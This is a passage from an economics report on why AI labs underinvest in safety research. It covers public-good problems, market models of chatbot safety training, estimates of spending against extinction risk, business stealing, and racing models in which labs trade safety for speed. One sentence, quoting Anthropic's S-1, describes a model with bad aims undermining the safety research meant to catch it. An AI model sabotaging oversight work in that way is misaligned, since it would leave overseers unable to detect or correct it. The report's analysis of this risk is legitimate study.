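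These deals suggest that investors don't always want quick results, but they still fit the theory of private returns quite well. Safe Superintelligence has published almost none of its research, so if it succeeds, its investors could keep much of the gain. They may also have expected to profit sooner by selling the company, since a team of famous researchers is valuable to a larger lab even if its project fails. The investors were also buying a share in a superintelligence as well as in its safety, and nobody has shown that they would have paid $3 billion for a safety method that the company then gave away.

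### Safety that customers will pay for

Some safety research has paid off very well commercially. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted a way to make AI systems do what people want when nobody can write the goal down exactly. Five years later the method helped turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions and followed instructions. OpenAI benefited greatly, and so did competitors that used the published method.

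A bank will choose a chatbot that doesn't reveal account details over one that does. But no bank will pay much extra for a model that slightly lowers the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, since a bank gets the same protection if somebody else pays.

Copying by rivals also affects the two kinds of work differently. If every chatbot becomes equally good at protecting account details, the first firm to manage it loses a selling point. But if a lab finds a way to prevent a catastrophe, it wants rivals to copy the method, because a disaster caused by a rival could harm it just as badly. It therefore has good reason to publish, and the Arora studies' finding about rivals shouldn't apply to it. However, the lab still has a reason to let someone else pay for the work.

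In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled the kind of safety that customers notice. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Sometimes the chatbot makes a costly mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. More safety training makes such mistakes rarer.

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it separately over the fee for using the model. Next, the agencies decide how much extra safety training to do with their own data, and finally they choose how much to sell. At each step everyone maximises profit, knowing what has already happened and anticipating what comes next. An agency's cost per sale is

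a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reduces the effect of the provider's data, which fits travel bookings less well than the agency's own. The parameter b determines how much money better training can save, β determines how quickly mistakes become rarer as the data grows, and a covers all other costs.

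An agency keeps adding data until the next batch would cost more than it saves. If the provider does more, the agency does less, but total safety never falls as a result.

The agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from the others. The agency gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. By Tsoy's formulas, if there are five agencies, their services are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1, each agency aims for about 53% more safety training than would be most profitable for the industry.

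In this example, the best level for the public is about 3% higher than the one the agencies choose, if the benefit to consumers from cheaper and more plentiful travel services also counts. Even that figure leaves out the direct harm that mistakes do to customers. More competition can also reduce safety. Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about 17%, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training.

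The provider, by contrast, pays for its training before the fees are settled, and then has to share the resulting gain with the agencies when they bargain. Suppose it gets half the gain through a subscription fee, ρ is 0.5 and the agencies also do some training. The provider then does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. All the agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains alone.

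In that example the customers' chatbots are no less safe, because each agency does the training that the provider left out. But the industry wastes money by paying five times for training that the provider could have done once. Where the agencies do no training of their own, a shortfall by the provider makes the product less safe. But the provider may also do more than the industry would like, because the agencies' rivalry makes them willing to pay more for safety. With the same five agencies and an even split of the gain, the effect of this rivalry outweighs the provider's tendency to do too little.

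In the model, a legal minimum for safety can correct a shortfall, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies and fines for accidents would also increase safety training. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, that there is only one provider and that accidents don't hurt its reputation. Real providers compete and do suffer when their models go wrong, so they probably have more reason to invest than Tsoy's provider does.

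### Catastrophes

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The travel agencies pay for their own mistakes, which are frequent enough for firms to learn how much training reduces them. A catastrophe might happen only once, and most of its victims would never have bought anything from the company responsible.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated what preventing such a disaster would be worth to everyone. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up roughly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%.

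In his main example, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%.

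Nobody knows those inputs precisely, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount also falls to zero if the spending is five times less effective. The case for a huge budget therefore depends on how well safety research works, which is one of the things people know least about.

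In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend on reducing the risk was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and suggested at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year. That is close to the $337 billion that American businesses spent on research and development in 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*, and only a fifth of the $337 billion went to research. If safety took 3% of Anthropic's computing bill in early 2026, it cost about $540 million a year, and Jones's figure is more than 570 times that. The comparison is loose because Jones's figure covers anything that reduces the risk, not just research. A field with so few researchers also couldn't spend $310 billion well any time soon.

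We can also use Jones's value of life to compare what a project is worth to society with what it is worth to the company paying for it. Suppose a project would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the whole country. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, would lose all of its value in the disaster, so the project is worth 0.01% of that, or $150 million, to its shareholders as investors. If the project cost $200 million, a company that looked only at its own value would turn it down, although the benefit to Americans would be 1,700 times the cost. The shareholders and staff would die too, and may care more about that than the share price, but they would be just as safe if another company paid.

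Jones wrote that the labs' actions have "clearly huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no part in the decision, and asked whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would make every lab that buys chips contribute, including those that would otherwise wait for a competitor to do the research.

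## When do AI firms treat their market as zero-sum?

A lab that uses its chips for slow research may lose customers to a rival that used its chips for the next model. How much this should worry the lab depends on whether the total market is growing, whether one firm's advance lowers another's profit, and whether being first gives a firm a lasting advantage. People who call the AI business zero-sum tend to treat these three questions as one.

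A market can grow quickly while the firms in it still take business from each other. Suppose two labs equally split a market that grows from $40 billion to $80 billion in a year. Either lab can spend $5 billion on an extra training run. The better model would bring $4 billion of new business into the market and take $6 billion from the other lab. If both labs pay for a run, the $6 billion that each takes from the other cancels out.

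| Who pays for an extra run | Lab A's revenue, less the run | Lab B's revenue, less the run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40bn | $40bn |
| Only A | $45bn | $34bn |
| Both | $39bn | $39bn |

Each lab does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if neither had. Both still have nearly twice last year's $20 billion. The decision depends on what economists call business stealing, since 60% of the return on a run comes out of the other lab's revenue. The doubling of the market doesn't affect the decision. If each run brought in $6 billion of new business instead of $4 billion, both labs would gain. Customers get better models whether or not the labs gain.

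### Spillovers against business stealing

A rival's research can hurt a firm by taking its customers and help it by giving its engineers ideas. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measured both effects across several hundred American firms, using data from the early 1980s to 2001.

To tell the effects apart, Bloom and colleagues measured how close each pair of firms was in technology, based on the fields of their patents, and in the market, based on the industries where they made their sales. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but mostly sold different things. For each firm, the economists then added up all other firms' research spending twice, first giving more weight to firms with similar technology and then to firms with similar products. Like Arora and colleagues, they also used changes in research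 tax breaks to separate spillovers from the effect of a field becoming promising.

The gains from spillovers were much larger than the losses to competitors. When firms with similar technology did 10% more research, a firm's market value was about 4% higher. When firms with similar products did 10% more, its market value was a little under 1% lower. Bloom and colleagues estimated that an extra dollar of research returned about 55% to society and 21% to the firm that spent it. In a 2005 draft, they also found spillovers in pharmaceuticals, computer hardware and telecommunication equipment when they looked at each separately.

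On average, corporate research in that period was far from zero-sum. Frontier labs are unusual, though, because they use nearly the same techniques and sell to nearly the same customers. Knowledge spillovers and the loss of customers to rivals should therefore both be strong for them, and an average over the whole economy can't settle which is stronger. Even a large spillover doesn't make a lab feel safer, because other firms get the benefit and the lab can still lose its customers.

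### Racing to be first

Business stealing is most extreme when the winner takes everything. Glenn Loury published a model of such a race in 1979. Each firm pays a sum at the start, the discovery then arrives at a random time, and the first firm to make it gets the whole prize. If n identical firms enter, each can expect

V × h / (r + n × h) − c

Here V is the prize, c is what each firm pays, r is the discount rate and h is the rate at which a firm makes the discovery. In Loury's full model, h rises with c, but a fixed h is enough to show the main result.

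Suppose the prize is $10 billion, entry costs $2 billion, the discount rate is 10% and h is 0.2 a year, so that a lab working alone would wait five years on average. A single lab can expect a net gain of $4.7 billion. Two labs can expect $2 billion each, three about $0.9 billion each and four about $0.2 billion each. A fifth would expect a loss, so four enter. Together they can expect to gain $0.9 billion, much less than one lab would alone. The other three labs spend $6 billion to enter, which cuts the average wait to 15 months, but getting the prize sooner is worth only $2.2 billion.

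Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz also showed in 1980 that firms competing to be first can spend more on research than the discovery justifies. Whether they do depends on how much of the discovery's value the winner keeps. If the discovery in the example were worth $80 billion to society and the winner still got $10 billion, four labs would be the right number. With spillovers as large as Bloom and colleagues found, a race may only bring research spending closer to the right level.

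How a firm reacts to a new rival depends on when it pays for research. In Loury's model, firms pay at the start, and each spends less when another joins, although total spending rises. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed the model in 1980 so that firms pay year by year until one wins, and then each spends more when another joins. AI labs do some of both, since they sign computing contracts years ahead but can move chips and staff between projects at any time.

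### Close rivals and laggards

Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued in 2005 that the effect of competition on research also depends on how far apart the firms are. If two evenly matched rivals each earn $2 billion, and either could earn $6 billion by pulling ahead, the gain from a breakthrough is $4 billion. If tougher competition cuts what evenly matched rivals earn to $0.5 billion each, the gain rises to $5.5 billion, so both have more reason to do research. But a firm that has fallen behind, earns nothing and could at best catch up would see its gain fall from $2 billion to $0.5 billion, so it may stop trying.

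As competition increases, evenly matched rivals try harder to get ahead, so more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged laggard. Research therefore rises with competition at first and later falls, in an upside-down U. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the patents of British companies between 1973 and 1994. It may not hold everywhere, since Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013 and found that patenting fell slightly as competition increased.

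The leading AI labs resemble the theory's level rivals, and they spend heavily on research, as it predicts. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, reported that Anthropic used about $9.7 billion of computing power to develop models in the first half of 2026, or about 60% of its revenue. (This exceeds the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes gave for all computing and infrastructure, so the two figures must be defined differently.) The theory fits laggards less well. After its Llama 4 models disappointed users in 2025, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose founder became the head of Meta's AI work. Meta could pay for that out of its advertising profits, and it may have hoped to overtake its rivals, not just catch up.

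### Which research gets the money

Loury's and Aghion's models are about the amount of research, but rivalry also affects its direction. The fourth lab in the race above expects to win $2.2 billion before costs. Most of that would otherwise have gone to the other three labs, since the fourth adds only about $0.3 billion to the value of the discovery by bringing it forward. If the lab could instead spend the same $2 billion on a project nobody else was attempting, with an expected payoff of $2.1 billion, it would still join the race, even though the other project would create more than six times as much value.

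Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani worked out a more general version in 2021. In their model, competing firms crowd into the most promising fields because each newcomer ignores how much it reduces the chances of the firms already there.

The problem is worse for long-horizon safety research, because the lab that does it couldn't collect even the $2.1 billion. Competition can therefore raise a lab's research budget while lowering safety's share of it. Safety spending can still grow. If the budget triples while safety's share falls from 10% to 6%, safety spending rises by 80%, though more capable models may require an even larger increase.

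Competition can still encourage safety work that customers notice and that doesn't delay a release, because this work gives a lab an edge over an equally capable competitor.

### How much AI firms take from each other

The market is growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025, while OpenAI's rose from about $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Neither could have got most of its growth from the other. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

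Yet the same quarter also provides evidence of business stealing. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others that summer because users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in three months, which was slow only compared with its own earlier growth. Lab B in the example is in much the same position, since its revenue rises by less than it would have without the rival's new model. Mowshowitz also mentioned a possible seasonal dip, so OpenAI may not have caused all of the slowdown.

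In a 2025 survey of 100 technology chiefs at large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said they used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic may both benefit when a company buys from each of them, but a customer that already has both installed can move its work from one to the other in an afternoon. Garfinkle thought AI risked becoming a commodity, a product for which buyers simply take the cheapest version.

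Business stealing hurts AI firms less while chips are scarce, because a lab with more customers than it can serve can replace any that leave. In 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described a "vertical wall of demand", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The shortage may ease as new data centres open. Anthropic has warned investors that some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that it could end up paying for equipment it barely uses, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). A lab in that position would have a strong reason to go after its rivals' customers.

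### Does the first lab win for good?

Leads in AI have been short so far. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it took a competitor, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, about a year to match it. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which reasoned at length before answering, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but added that "the lead could be fleeting", and by the autumn Mowshowitz was writing about Anthropic's rough patch. If followers always catch up this fast, a lab that pauses for a few months loses some sales but can win them back.

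Some people at the labs expect this to change once AI systems can do AI research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its own software. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw at least a 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems building their own successors.

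Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. That is his paraphrase, and companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic's other statements are consistent with his reading. Mills reported that the company acknowledged its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Claude models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a model with bad aims could undermine the work meant to catch it.

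Automated research would not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose one lab is three months ahead when it automates its research, and that this triples its pace. Three months later, its rival reaches the same point and automates too. By then the leader has done work that would once have taken nine months, so the gap in ability has tripled. But the rival is still only three months behind in calendar time, and will stay three months behind if it follows the same path. To make its advantage permanent, the leader has to use those months for something the rival can't undo, such as locking in customers or chip supplies, or speed up in ways the rival can't copy. Nobody knows whether that is possible.

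The belief that the market is zero-sum can affect spending even if it is wrong. A lab that expects the winner to keep everything will value a month's lead very highly, and a ten-year safety project offers no lead. The lab will also see little point in pausing development alone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supports a pause only if other well-resourced labs near the frontier, in several countries, stop on the same terms.

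### Rivals that own parts of each other

Competing AI firms can have a financial stake in each other's success. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after Anthropic's public offering, and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon could reach 23.8% by converting the rest of its loan notes into shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two stakes at more than $300 billion at the offer price and noted that both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that cloud marketplaces, where companies like these resell software, supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

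Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, though later fundraising may have reduced that. Microsoft, Nvidia and several other suppliers also agreed to buy shares in Anthropic's offering. Nvidia committed $10 billion and has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. Even SpaceX, which owns xAI, gains when Anthropic grows. Garfinkle reported that Anthropic will buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029.

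Some economists think that owners with stakes in competing firms soften the competition between them. An investor with equal stakes in two airlines gains nothing when one takes a passenger from the other, and would prefer both to charge more. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that such common ownership had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%. In 2022 Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this, finding that the result came from the market shares used in the measure of common ownership, not from who owned the airlines.

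Owning a stake in a rival probably does little to weaken competition between AI labs. When Google takes $1 of profit from Anthropic, it loses about 14 cents through its stake but still gains 86 cents overall, so it has a strong reason to compete. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it has no stake that would give it a reason to hold back. Nvidia's stakes may increase competition, because it sells chips to all of these labs and earns more when they try to outspend each other.

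These investors also have few votes. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which have a claim on profits but generally no vote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic stated in its S-1 that these shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets the votes. At OpenAI, the nonprofit appoints the board, and Microsoft's stake doesn't let it choose directors.

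A supplier without voting rights can still influence a lab through contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A lab that has to hit a revenue target to get its next payment will find it harder to move chips from customers to slow research.

In principle, common owners could be good for safety research. Miguel Antón and colleagues found that common ownership was associated with more innovation where spillovers between firms were large relative to business stealing, because a common owner gains when one firm's research benefits another. Safety research fits this case better than almost any other research, since every lab could use a method for preventing catastrophes and it would take no customers from anyone. An investor with a stake in every lab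 would gain from such a method whichever lab paid for it, but at Anthropic the large investors best placed to see this mostly hold non-voting shares.

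## Does competition make firms trade safety for speed?

In Loury's model of a patent race, too many firms compete for one prize, and the worst result is wasted money. An AI race could end worse, because a firm might win by skipping precautions and then cause a disaster that harms everyone. Several economists and AI researchers have modeled such races, but their models contain no data on what labs do, so they can only show what follows from their assumptions.

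### Skill, caution and luck

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

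c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if another team does, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. They call e "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity is roughly the share of the value of success that a firm misses by coming second.

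Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium depends on what the teams know. For two teams with µ at 1.5 and e at 1, dropping every precaution gains a team one point, or two-thirds of the range of capability.

Suppose neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or about 0.67 percentage points, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. With n teams, the gain and the loss balance at

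s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here s is 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%.

If each team instead knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team takes few precautions, because they pay off only when it wins and it will probably lose. With two teams and e at 1, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

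If each team knows both teams' capabilities, only the gap between those capabilities matters. When e is 1, the weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it is willing to drop every precaution. The stronger team can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is 52%.

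The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Enmity raises the danger because it makes winning worth more compared with letting someone else succeed. Adding teams raises it partly because each team wins less often, so its own precautions protect it less often. The top two teams are also likely to be closer together, with the average gap falling from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five. Under public information, the leader's safety level depends on that gap.

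More information can raise the risk of disaster even when skill matters far more than caution. If µ is 10 instead of 1.5, two teams with e at 1 take every precaution when neither knows any capabilities. The chance of disaster is 1.3% when each team knows only its own capability and almost 10% when both teams know both capabilities. In the first case, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means the other team must be weak too. In the second, even two very capable teams cut corners if they are closely matched.

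For the same reason, adding teams doesn't always make the race more dangerous. When µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because a disaster would require all five to be weak.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case where nobody knows anything, because nobody could tell which approach would work. Labs now test one another's models as soon as they come out, so the situation is closer to public information, though labs still keep unreleased models private.

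The harm from information also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states racing for a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718..., not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At zero, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the rule approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. When m is 6, a state that is half a point ahead wins 95% of the time, and one that is a tenth of a point ahead wins 65% of the time.

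When a lead is less decisive, states gain less by cutting corners, and the danger usually falls. In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m, the decisiveness of a lead, is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close gain less from recklessness than they would if a lead were more decisive.

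Emery-Xu and colleagues think the history of the atomic bomb fits their account of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed they could build a bomb soon. The US tested one in 1945 while some of its physicists still worried, despite reassuring calculations, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But the US had entered the war by 1942, which would have made it hurry even if the physics had stayed uncertain.

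### More firms, less safety

The teams in Armstrong's model can't move people or chips from one use to another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

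If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This resembles the case of Armstrong's teams when they know nothing. Each of two equal firms expects its own precautions to matter half the time, while each of ten expects them to matter only a tenth of the time. Extra speed, however, raises a firm's chance of winning at every rival's expense.

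Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI also has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, yet firms keep racing. Suppose, for illustration, that the winner gains $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $150 billion. With a few firms, the chance of catastrophe might be 30%, so the winner's expected gain is 0.7 × $100 billion − 0.3 × $150 billion, or $25 billion. With more firms and less safety, the chance might be 50%, which gives the winner an expected loss of $25 billion.

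Every firm would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it, the other firms each expect to lose $75 billion, because they face the same catastrophe without a chance at the prize. So a firm that is sure somebody will build AGI would rather do it itself. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well "hope to be the one that wins".

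A worse catastrophe doesn't change this reasoning. If it cost each firm $1.5 trillion, winning would mean an expected loss of $700 billion and losing would mean an expected loss of $750 billion. Winning would still be better by $50 billion, because the expected cost of the catastrophe is the same either way. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) derived this result for two players deciding when to deploy AGI, and found that a larger disaster widens the range of conditions in which they deploy it at an expected loss.

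The cancellation is exact only if a rival would deploy AGI anyway and just as dangerously. Suppose instead that a firm's withdrawal in the example would make the remaining race safer. If a catastrophe would cost $150 billion, withdrawing would have to cut its probability by more than 33 percentage points to be better for the firm than certain victory. If it would cost $1.5 trillion, a cut of just over 3 points would be enough. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal to a firm that thinks its own choice affects the risk. It hardly matters to a firm that thinks the race will go on unchanged without it, which a lab's leaders have an obvious motive to believe.

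In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources also make catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, because firms put enough of them into safety. Above that number, they make catastrophe more likely.

The sign probably changes because slowing down delays AGI less when firms have more resources. Suppose two firms would each take ten years on average to reach AGI alone, so the first success would come after five years on average. If one firm halves its speed, the average wait grows by 20 months. If both firms had twice the resources and worked twice as fast, the same choice would add only 10 months. Firms that want AGI have less reason to hurry when it is already near, so they can put more into safety. Firms that fear AGI but are racing anyway have less reason to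 slow down, because doing so delays it less.

In a market with few firms, limiting AI chips could delay AGI but also make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But nobody knows the critical number of firms for the real industry, or whether the industry is above or below it, so a government couldn't use the model to decide whether to ration chips or subsidise them.

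Bueno de Mesquita also concluded that AI firms could be acting out of self-interest when their executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a common rule would relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm that mainly wanted to keep new rivals out could also support regulation, so the model can't show which motive an executive has.

### Separating the prize from the shared hazard

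Firms in these races have two reasons to go too fast. Each wants the prize, and each ignores the harm its haste does to the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the contest for the prize from the shared hazard, which is the risk that one firm causes a disaster that harms them all.

Gan's model follows three labs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months.

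In this model, the danger at each moment depends on how capable the AI is and how fast it is improving. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year's worth cuts the risk at every later stage by about 64%. Speed is therefore dangerous even though no lab takes chips from its safety team, because the labs reach the most dangerous systems before they have learned enough about safety.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys them all. If they survive, one lab wins a prize worth half the industry's final value, and finishing early improves a lab's odds. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

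A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The reduction it demands is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds (7.5%) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). With three labs, the formula gives about 8.3%. Gan measures danger as a monthly rate that adds up over time, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if it cuts that total by at least 0.083.

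If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab gains or loses a lead, and the rule reflects the harm to all of them. The discount rate is then the only remaining reason not to delay, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.25%, whereas racing labs require 33 times as much to accept the same delay.

| What the three labs do | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
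|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Race, but each counts the harm it does to the others | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Choose separately, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe, though those estimates are not specific to a race at full speed. When Gan used 25% instead, the common rule lowered the risk to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and following the rule shrank from 69 percentage points to 21.

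Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to use half their computing power for capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for the prize to make labs race this hard, since discounting and the shared hazard together account for only 0.75 of the 8.3%. It can't show that the prize does make them race this hard. If the contest were half as decisive, labs would use 8% of their computing power for capability research and face a 49% risk.

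How much of the risk comes from competition depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the reward for arriving early first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the original risk and the risk under the common rule. If the labs first count the harm they do to each other, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the reward afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. Neither order is more correct, because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning. With a 25% risk as the input, the average falls to 44%, making the shared hazard the bigger cause.

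The common rule in the table leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt. Labs finish within six years only because Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling, to nearly 3,000 times its starting level. It is hard to see who would pay for all those chips while models were barely improving. A rule that may delay the finish by no more than a year can cut the risk to 47% at best.

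In Gan's model, two racing labs would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% risk, while four would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. Gan assumes here that each lab carries an equal part of a fixed total hazard. If every new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may devote less computing power to capability research as their number grows, but the overall risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, which ranged from one lab to five.

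Requiring more safety research reduces risk less when labs respond by racing harder. If every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Combining the same safety requirement with a common rule on capability research lowers the risk to 4.1%.

### Open publication and restraint by one lab

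Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being required to. No lab could get ahead, so they would have no reason to race. Each lab would also gain less from its own research, because its effort would account for only a third of the industry's progress. Its benefit would then match the share of the danger that it takes into account. Companies cut back on useful science when the results leak to rivals, and they would cut back on dangerous research for much the same reason.

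Publication in this sense is very different from the public information in Armstrong's race, where teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't copy them, so they learn only whether they need to hurry.

Publication would work less well in practice. A lab that published after six months would still have a six-month lead, and any lab could keep its best work private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, and people who might misuse them. Google DeepMind's embargo on some papers suggests that labs are becoming more secretive.

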